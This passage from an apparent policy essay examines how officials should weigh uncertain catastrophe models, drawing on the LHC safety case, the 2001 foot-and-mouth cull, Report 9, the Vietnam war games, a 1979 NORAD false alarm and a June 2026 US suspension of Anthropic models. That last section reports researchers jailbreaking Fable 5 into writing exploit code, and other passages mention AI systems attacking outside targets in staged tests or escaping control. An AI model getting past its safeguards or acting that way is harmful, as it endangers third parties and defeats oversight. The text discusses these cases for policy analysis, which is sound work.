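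The easiest check is to vary the assumptions. If doubling one input barely changes the result, officials needn't argue about that input. If a small change to an input moves the estimated risk from 3% to 15%, they know to examine that input and not to quote either figure alone. But analysts can vary only the assumptions they have noticed, so a cause they overlooked will be missing from every run.

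### Allowing for a mistaken argument

All these checks leave some chance that the argument is wrong, and the final estimate should include it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and the total probability is their sum:

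P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The risk calculated in a report is only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument holds (A). Whoever writes the report can examine a doubtful step in the argument, but can't fully allow for the chance that the whole argument is mistaken.

Ord and colleagues developed this point using the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics, some of whom sued, feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An earlier American accelerator had raised a similar fear, that it might produce a form of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. Physicists responded that cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One influential calculation gave a risk below two in a billion per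 year.

That calculation took about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The reasoning was in fact flawed, because any observers must live on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this flaw when the accelerator had already been running for five years. Their estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

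For the new collider, Ord and colleagues assumed for illustration that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the total probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster given an unsound argument would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for such a low figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* recalls that one physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small mostly reflects how unlikely the disaster is if the physics is right, but the only serious risk comes from the possibility that the physics is wrong.

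The physicists' best protection was to use several arguments. The main safety analysis first argued that black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of certain dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The whole case fails only if all three arguments do, which would happen one time in a million if each had a 1% chance of failing and their errors were independent.

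To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at the theory, the model built from it, and the calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

An AI forecast can fail in three ways. It may be wrong that AI research will speed itself up. This would be a failure of theory, like Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, which failed because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. The forecast may also describe the speed-up with the wrong equations. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test understood radioactive decay but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as predicted. Finally, the forecast's code may do something that its programmers didn't intend. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected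 metric ones.

### When the model is alarming

With a tiny estimate, almost any doubt raises the risk. With a high one, doubt usually lowers it. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a developer's next system will cause the harm. Officials put the theory at 60%, the model at 50% if the theory is right, and the calculations at 85%, which gives about 25% trust in the argument. If the argument is unsound, they think the risk is 1%. Then

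P(X) = 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75 ≈ 10.8%

This is far below 40% but still more than twice the 5% threshold for a suspension. If they trusted the argument only 10%, the result would be 0.04 + 0.009 = 4.9%, just below the threshold.

One objection is that the officials have replaced one doubtful number with two others. Nobody has a record of arguments about AI catastrophes that would show that 25% are sound, and the risk if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are usually unavailable, and they use rough evidence where they can. Journal retraction rates, for example, suggest that at least one in a thousand scientific arguments has a serious flaw, and the rate for long-range AI forecasts is surely much higher.

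The table shows how much the guesses matter in this case.

| Trust in the argument | Risk if unsound: 0.1% | Risk if unsound: 1% | Risk if unsound: 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| 25% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 20.1% | 20.5% | 22.0% |

Anyone whose trust in the argument exceeds 12.5% should support the suspension, whatever they think of the second number, because 12.5% of 40% is already 5%. Nobody should close the developer on the strength of this model, because even complete trust gives only 40%, and closure needed at least 50% to beat doing nothing. The officials can therefore settle a good deal without agreeing on either guess. If their guesses for the second number range from 0.1% to 4%, disagreement about it affects the choice only when their trust in the argument lies between about 3% and 12%.

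The correction is easy to abuse close to the threshold. If the second number is 1%, an official who dislikes the suspension can put the trust at 10% instead of 11% and never have to explain the difference. It would be safer to set the level of trust from the checks described above, before anyone learns what the model predicts. But if officials automatically gave every model 10% trust, a modeller could cheat by claiming 90% instead of 40%, which would raise the final estimate from 4.9% to 9.9%. Officials should therefore require better evidence before they give a more extreme claim the same trust.

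The second guess, P(X|not A), also needs thought. When an argument for danger fails, the system may still cause harm by a route the argument never mentioned, and some errors make a risk look too small. An analyst who sets P(X|not A) to zero ignores both possibilities.

Officials should avoid discounting an estimate twice for the same doubts. Carlsmith says he had already tried, if hazily, to allow for his general doubts about such predictions and for the fact that most of his friends and colleagues share his worries. Multiplying his 5% by 25% to allow for model error would count at least some of these doubts again.

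A developer's reassuring figures need the same correction. If a safety case puts the risk at one in 10,000, but officials think there is a 10% chance that the case is unsound and a 5% risk if it is, the total risk is about 0.5%, fifty times the developer's figure. That is too low to justify a suspension, but officials who correct only the alarming models will consistently underestimate the risk.

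### The cost of dismissing every alarm

A sceptic can find a flaw in any model of an unprecedented event, so a government that waits for a flawless one will never act. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* recalls the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large trials to draw on either, and NASA dismissed their concerns. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, officials have to use rough probabilities, whether or not they state them.

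Some people object that this reasoning would let anyone stop anything by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The objection would be fair if the alleged risk were one in a trillion, but it is weak here because many researchers estimate the risk at several per cent or more. Ord and colleagues add that when an act has no plausible way of ending the world, such as dropping a pencil, not doing it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two fears cancel out. There are plausible ways for a powerful AI system to do great harm, although stopping one developer may also be dangerous.

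An estimate of 4.9% is also a poor reason to do nothing. If a government received 20 such warnings about independent dangers, and decided against a suspension each time because the estimate fell just short of 5%, the chance that at least one warning was right would be about 63%. Rejecting the suspensions could still be reasonable, since by assumption each would cost slightly more than the harm it averts on average. But a smaller measure can have a lower threshold. In the units of the worked example, an outside evaluation that cost 0.1 and averted 5% of the loss would have a threshold of only 2%, so a warning too weak to justify a suspension could easily justify an evaluation.

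## What happened when governments acted on simulations

For decades, governments have used simulations to make decisions about epidemics and wars, and scholars have studied some of those decisions closely. The famous cases show how a result can get distorted as it passes from the people who produce it to the people who act on it. They can't show how often simulations mislead, because few people write about a simulation that led to an uneventful decision.

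### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

In February 2001, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out in Britain. Vets normally fight it by quickly slaughtering the animals on infected farms and any others those animals may have infected. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) describes the early efforts as sluggish. The agriculture ministry was unprepared and still recovering from criticism over mad cow disease, so an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers began helping to set policy.

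The models calculated how foot-and-mouth disease would spread from farm to farm. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) describes a version in which the rate of infection between two farms depends on the number of cattle and sheep on each and the distance between them. Modellers could simulate the epidemic many times under different rules and compare the results. According to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*, a team at Imperial College London found that the best policy was to slaughter sick animals within 24 hours and then cull livestock in a ring around the infected farm.

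Culling the animals on neighbouring farms removes some that are infected but show no signs, and leaves the virus fewer targets nearby. An epidemic grows when each infected farm infects 1.4 others on average, but if the cull prevents a third of those infections, the average falls to about 0.93 and the epidemic shrinks.

On 27 March the government introduced the "contiguous cull" of livestock on farms next to infected ones. The Imperial team's paper did not appear online until 13 April, so most outside scientists could not check it before the killing began. By the end of September the disease had reached 2,026 farms, and officials had culled animals on another 8,570 as a precaution, including farms in separate local culls. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* gives the lost income as £6.5 billion.

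The number of animals killed is uncertain. Kahn gives nearly six million, while *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) gives about ten million. The counts may differ partly because they include different animals. For example, about 2.3 million were killed for welfare reasons rather than to control the disease.

Kitching and colleagues blame "unvalidated predictive models" for the policy and call the episode a warning about scientific opportunism. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues argue more specifically, in *Destructive tension*, that traditional measures had brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. If they are right, each infected farm was by then infecting fewer than one other on average, and the cull at most shortened an epidemic that was already ending. New cases would have kept appearing for a while either way,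 because farmers report an infection only some time after it happens.

The modellers defend the cull by arguing that it saved farms overall. Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic with and without it, and found that fewer farms lost their livestock when officials culled animals on neighbouring farms, even counting those farms. This was true although the real cull tended to target sheep and lower-risk farms, while the disease mostly struck farms with cattle. In their simulations, culling every neighbouring farm worked better still.

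This is a serious reply, but it is less independent than it looks. The study used an adapted version of a model developed during the epidemic, estimated its parameters from the same epidemic, and had one of the original modellers, Matt Keeling, among its authors. If the model overestimates how much disease spread between neighbouring farms, it will also overestimate what the cull achieved. The two critiques are not fully independent of each other either, since Thrusfield was an author of both. The dispute continues because nobody can rerun the 2001 epidemic without the cull.

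*The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* notes that Keeling's model reproduced the regional pattern well, but that its simulations identified only about 12% of the farms that reported cases. A minister might use such a model to decide how many vets to send to Cumbria, but its predictions are a weak reason to kill the animals on a particular farm.

Christley, Mort and colleagues studied policy documents and 24 interviews with scientists, officials and advisers for *Wrong, but Useful* (2013). They conclude that a model's authority sometimes depends mainly on its political function rather than on beliefs about its quality. The government's chief scientist, David King, told Parliament that the modelling projected what "the outcome would be" under various controls. A scientific paper about the same model said only that it could be used to explore the expected effects.

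It seems that a ministry losing control needed instructions, and that the models provided a rule officials could apply with a map. Careful case-by-case judgement by vets would have been harder to announce and slower to carry out. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that officials compared several models and picked the most drastic, which Christley and colleagues don't show.

An agency facing an AI emergency could easily do the same. It might prefer a model that supports closing one company to one that supports three months of measurement, because only the first gives a minister an order to sign. It is useful to ask whether officials would have accepted the same model if its results had favored waiting.

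In other respects the AI case is harder. The foot-and-mouth modellers had the locations of farms and records of how infections had spread, while AI modellers have no past catastrophe to fit their models to. Officials never fully implemented the contiguous cull, and a month after it began they allowed exemptions for some cattle and rare breeds. A large AI developer can resist an order, including in court, far more effectively than a farmer can, so a model that assumes full compliance will probably overstate what the order achieves. A model that describes the industry well may also be a poor guide to the one company named in the order.

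### Report 9 and the half million deaths

On 16 March 2020 another Imperial team published a simulation that became far more famous, in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). They built an artificial population with realistic households, schools and workplaces, and let the new coronavirus spread through it. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and that 0.9% of infections in Great Britain would be fatal. They projected that if nobody did anything, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

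The report gave several conditional forecasts, and the first was the least realistic. The table shows the figures for Great Britain.

| Policy | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Three months of isolating cases, quarantining households and protecting the over-70s | about 250,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone, with distancing switched on and off as needed | 85,000–98,000 |
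| The same, plus closing schools and universities when needed | 8,700–39,000 |

The last two rows cover two years, and their ranges depend on how many intensive-care cases officials wait for before they act. The second policy would still have needed at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Ferguson and colleagues therefore recommended the stricter measures, although they warned that these might have to last 18 months or more and could fail in the long run.

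They also stated that the inputs were uncertain and that the fatality rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths scale with that rate, the death toll in the first row could be as low as about 230,000 or as high as about 790,000. Even the low figure would have been a disaster, so the recommendation was less uncertain than the estimate.

A week after the report appeared, the British government ordered people to stay at home. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed policy in Britain and elsewhere. But officials were also watching Italian hospitals fill up, so it is hard to say how much the simulation influenced the order.

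Many readers missed that the estimate of 2.2 million US deaths assumed no measures or changes in behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues had called "unlikely". Healthcare Purchasing News presented the estimate as a plain prediction in its headline, *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of U.S. population, cause 2.2 million deaths* (2020). The World Economic Forum (2020) stated the assumption but wrongly called the scenario the worst case. The estimate left out extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, and a faster-spreading virus would have killed more people.

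The confusion grew when Ferguson told a parliamentary committee on 25 March that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) found from the original news article that the new figure assumed continuing restrictions and more hospital capacity. Some commentators treated it as a retreat from 510,000, but the two figures described different scenarios and didn't contradict each other.

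The lower forecast was wrong, since the official British death count passed 20,000 before the end of April. Over the next two years it passed 150,000, well above every figure in the table for the stricter policies. But these totals aren't a fair test of the model, because governments lifted and reimposed restrictions on their own schedule, new variants appeared and vaccines arrived. A conditional forecast can be properly tested only if its condition is met, and none of the policies in the table happened as written.

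### Why a heeded warning destroys its own test

A more serious problem is that the forecast of deaths if nothing was done can't be checked, because the people who believed it took action. Some people will conclude from the actual deaths that the warning was exaggerated, and others that it worked.

The same thing would happen after an AI developer's suspension. Suppose an alarming model gives a 40% chance of serious harm this year without a suspension and 1% with one, while a sceptical model gives 2% and 1%. If the government suspends the developer and the year is quiet, both models gave that outcome a 99% chance, so an official who thought them equally likely to be right should still think so. The government could have tested the warning only by leaving the developer alone and risking the harm. A quiet year would then have reduced the alarming model's chance of being right to about 38%, and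 harm would have raised it to about 95%.

Acting on warnings can distort forecasters' records. If officials heed the most credible warnings, those warnings can no longer be scored, and only the less credible ones count. A forecaster whose best warnings prevented disasters could look worse than one who never gave a useful warning. For example, the eighteen quiet days under the reported export controls in June 2026 can't show whether those controls were needed.

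Even after a government acts, it is sometimes possible to partly test the forecast of what would have happened otherwise. Ferguson and colleagues noted that hospital cases respond to new measures only after two or three weeks. Admissions in the first weeks after an order therefore mostly reflect earlier infections, and researchers can compare them with the forecast for an uncontrolled epidemic. They can also compare the forecast with what happens in places that act later, although people there may already have changed their behaviour.

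Testers can keep studying a suspended AI system by running it under confinement, whereas nobody can study the epidemic that Britain avoided through lockdown. If the alarm was based on attacks in staged tests, testers can check whether the attacks persist under other instructions. This would test whether the claim about the system's behaviour was right, but not whether that behaviour would have led to a catastrophe.

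AI forecasts are also harder to score because the developer can read them and respond before a government issues an order. If the developer adds safeguards, the forecast has done some good, but nobody can then check whether it was right. The developer might instead stop recording the incidents the forecast was based on, and the gap in the records could look like evidence that the danger had passed.

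### The Vietnam games of 1964

Sometimes officials ignore a simulation, and later events show whether it was right. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of political and military games called SIGMA about the conflict in Vietnam. According to the archive record for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, this game ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. It was meant to test the strategies the United States was proposing. A second game followed later that year.

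In the war games, the American side repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The experts playing North Vietnam responded to limited bombing by sending large numbers of soldiers into the south. According to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), the game's director concluded in 1964 that the north could probably withstand any air attacks or raids South Vietnam could then carry out, and still keep up the pressure. Other games in the series also pointed to a long and costly war, and to the importance of American public opinion.

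In early 1965 the United States began a sustained bombing campaign and landed Marines at Da Nang. American troops fought until 1973, and North Vietnam won two years later.

Senior officials took part in the games, and Schneider and Ganz found that two of them, CIA director John McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball, lost confidence in bombing as a result. In 1964, Ball wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk asking why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson.

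McNamara, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay all criticized the games' design for giving airpower too little weight. McNamara also thought it overemphasized human emotions and underemphasized rational calculations of damage.

These objections were self-serving, at least in LeMay's case, but they weren't absurd. An official in 1964 couldn't rule out that the results only reflected what the organisers already believed about bombing. The findings deserved attention mainly because they stayed the same when the players, scenarios and rules changed, though the same institution organised all the games.

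SIGMA also looks more accurate in hindsight than it was. The Hoover Institution states that the games accurately predicted when the bombing would begin and when the Marines would land. That is striking, but organisers have to put dates in a scenario, and people forget the many details that didn't come true. Judging how much weight such a warning deserves would require knowing how many similar games gave false warnings.

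The clearest fault was that the officials whose strategy had failed in the game could also discredit the game and decide whether the president heard about it. An AI developer's executives are in a similar position when a test goes badly before a launch, and so is a minister who has publicly backed the company. Sending the result and the objections to it directly to the decision-maker would at least ensure that, if they ignored the result, they did so deliberately. Publicity alone may not be enough. Schneider and Ganz point out that widely reported games about a war over Taiwan hadn't led the United States to build up its stocks of munitions.

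SIGMA is a better guide to exercises about a developer's reactions than to exercises about an AI system's behaviour. The Pentagon could find people who knew how North Vietnam's leaders thought, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system trying to escape human control. The developer can also study the exercise, publicly dispute its design and lobby against its conclusions, and companies already seem prepared to do so.

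### The missile attack of 9 November 1979

In the last case, nobody had meant to use the simulation for a decision. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. Staff couldn't immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for a real attack.

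Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning display matched what an all-out attack should look like. The warning also appeared at other command centres, so it didn't seem to be a local fault, but all the screens were repeating one source.

The instruments that would have detected a real attack provided better evidence. Warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but radars detected none. Officers at two other command centres noticed inconsistencies within a minute, and participants in an emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

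Several details remain uncertain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow fed the simulated attack into the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of investigation that his staff couldn't reproduce the exact failure, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. Kimball also writes that a famous 3 a.m. phone call to Carter's national security adviser took place in June 1980, but the National Security Archive places it on the night of this false alarm.

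Brown thought the episode was reassuring overall, because people and independent sensors had caught the mistake. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same error could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The checks worked, but it seems they did so partly because the day was otherwise quiet.

NORAD then built a separate site for developing and testing software. This removed one cause of false alarms but not the others. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five emergency conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. Simulated data caused one, a faulty computer component caused two, and a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch caused one each.

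A simulated AI incident could more easily lose the label marking it as simulated. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an analysis in Eurasia Review (October 2026), describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. The officer at the end of this chain sees three consistent documents, all derived from one fictional event. The article proposes attaching a durable record of origin to exercise material, and removing a label during an exercise to see whether anyone notices.

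A result can also reach a minister with only some of its context missing. For example, "The model attacked outside targets in 12% of runs of one staged test" could become "the model attacks outsiders 12% of the time." An official can often catch this by asking for the original record and the instructions the model received.

An alarm about an AI system would be harder to check than the missile alarm of 1979. Missiles give off heat and show up on radar, and analysts knew what an attack should look like because they had watched test launches for years. Nobody knows what the first hours of an AI catastrophe would look like, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. The developer could use those logs to prove that an alarming event was an exercise, but it could also falsely claim that a real event was an exercise. Officials therefore need evidence that the developer doesn't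 control, such as network traffic recorded by other companies or reports from the supposed victims.

Governments should also consider what their first precautions might provoke. The fighters launched in the false alarm of 1979 could land again, but journalists asked at the time what would happen if Soviet officers saw an American alert on their own warning systems and responded to it. An American official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good. A developer that sees a government preparing to seize its computers may move copies of its model abroad before anyone discovers that the alarm came from a test. Quietly checking the data centre's records for an hour would be a safer first step than sending in the police.

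## From a test result to a government order

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline about a day after a company told officials about a test. In the test, researchers had found a way past one model's safeguards, and officials had to decide within hours how dangerous that was.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

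Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

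The next day officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and it did not agree. Late that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to either model (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but gave no specific evidence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

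Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the third letter lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

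### Why the two sides read the finding differently

The government could cite Anthropic's own warnings. A White House official told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that the company had held an earlier version of Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking ability, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb. Someone then got past the safeguards within days of the release. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". They say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and fix the problem, and that export controls were a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration wanted the model available again as soon as possible, and denied any link to its earlier feud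 with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

Officials also had a concern unrelated to the jailbreak. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had threatened export controls weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. This concern fits the risk in Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does. If it was the main reason for the order, much of the public argument about Amazon's test was irrelevant. But the administration has not shown the public any evidence for it.

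Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

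Anthropic also objected to the procedure. People close to the company told reporters that officials had ordered it to take the models down within 90 minutes without giving details of the threat, and that the government had known about the release beforehand and had not objected. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a fair and transparent process.

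The central disagreement was about how much a small hole in a safeguard says about the chance of a large one. Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that Fable 5 had a broad weakness that attackers would soon find. If testers find a narrow jailbreak in 99% of models with such a weakness and in 90% of models without one, Amazon's finding raises the estimate only to about 5.5%. If they find one in just 20% of the sound models, it rises to about 21%. Anthropic's claim that every model has narrow jailbreaks was therefore a serious argument, and a government laboratory could have checked it. (Evaluation awareness, which complicates staged tests, matters less here, because a jailbreak test mainly asks what a user can get out of the model.)

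### What the public was shown

The best public evidence compares the model with others. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

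Anthropic ran the comparison itself, though, and had an obvious interest in the result. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Both could be right, since the official was talking about what the underlying model could do and Anthropic was talking about what the researchers had got out of it. The government doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its own.

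The public learned almost nothing about the likely harm. Neither side estimated how many attackers would use the jailbreak, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, but the model had been public for only three days.

The comparison with other models also affects the estimate of harm, because an order prevents only the damage that attackers couldn't do with another model. Suppose a suspension does 1 unit of harm and the possible loss from attacks is 100 units. If the suspension would prevent 80% of that loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1.25%. If nine in ten attackers could switch to another model, the suspension would prevent only 8%, and the threshold would rise to 12.5%.

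The harms of the suspension are easier to see than its benefits. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it overnight. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner said the order also cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

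The government gained earlier access to future models and a promise of quick warnings about jailbreaks. It may also have gained time to harden its own national security systems. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had done this, which might take a few weeks. The quoted parts of Lutnick's later letters mention Anthropic's safeguards and commitments instead, so it is unclear whether the government hardened its systems.

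The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that about the old ones, the original order looks harder to justify, but Anthropic is the only public source for what they concluded.

The public evidence was easily enough to justify an urgent demand for a fix and a second test. A suspension of a few days is also defensible if officials had seen intelligence that the public hasn't. But it's hard to justify suspending access for eighteen days, or including Mythos 5, based on the jailbreak alone.

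### What Congress asked

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick requesting the technical evaluations behind the order, the results for other models, and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for a reply by 26 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave a partial answer to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, but he didn't say what CAISI had found. Other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

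On 3 August five Democratic senators sent nine questions to Lutnick and other senior officials. They cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason for the government not to be passive, but argued that unpredictable orders would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the suspension, though the suspension may not have caused the rise. The table summarises the letter, which the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) published.

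| What the senators asked about | What was publicly known by early September |
|---|---|
| Standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict | No published standard |
| Legal authority, including over foreigners inside the United States | The first letter cited two export control provisions |
| Who assesses the risk and who decides | Kessler named CAISI for assessments; Lutnick signed the letters |
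| A role for independent experts | No public answer |
| The developer's rebuttal: notice, technical evidence, deadlines, emergency standards and appeal | No published process |
| Criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions | The letters mention safeguards and commitments but set no criteria |
| Legal basis and records for informal demands backed by threats | No public answer |
| Ways to avoid cutting off US customers, allies and foreign staff who pose no threat | The second letter exempted some organisations and employees |
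| Whether such orders help Chinese developers | No public answer |

The sixth question, which is the most useful for future cases, is how officials will distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a weakness the developer can fix, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Each warrants a different response, but officials did not specify in the June order which one they thought they had found.

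The senators gave the administration 30 days, and it doesn't appear to have published a reply. A presidential order had also set a 1 August deadline for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. That date passed without a publicly confirmed framework, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). On 1 September Lutnick told Axios that the government now trusted Anthropic, saying "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). Other developers still don't know which test result would lead to an order or what would end it.

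### How the European Commission would have to proceed

The European Commission couldn't have acted in June, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only began on 2 August 2026. The AI Act answers some of the senators' questions by letting the Commission request documents, then evaluate a model, then restrict it. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole. Article 93 requires a serious and substantiated concern before the Commission can request safeguards, but it doesn't repeat this condition for restricting or recalling a model, even though a recall is harsher.

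Article 94 gives the developer the same procedural rights as companies that sell physical products in the EU. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Under these rules, Anthropic would probably have seen the evidence and had a formal chance to answer it. But a full evaluation and a ten-day hearing could easily take longer than the US suspension lasted, and attackers could use a serious jailbreak in the meantime. The Commission's main sanction for defiance is a fine, which may come long after the damage.

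### What a court can do with a predicted catastrophe

A court may have to judge a prediction of disaster when someone asks it to stop a developer, or when a developer challenges a government order. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court set out the test for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts until the case is decided. Plaintiffs must show that they will probably win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Court rejected a looser rule that required only a possibility of irreparable harm.

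A 5% chance of catastrophe isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense, so a strict judge could refuse an injunction that an expected-value calculation would support. An older formula by the appeals judge Richard Posner, from *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), has the opposite problem. He would grant the injunction when

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

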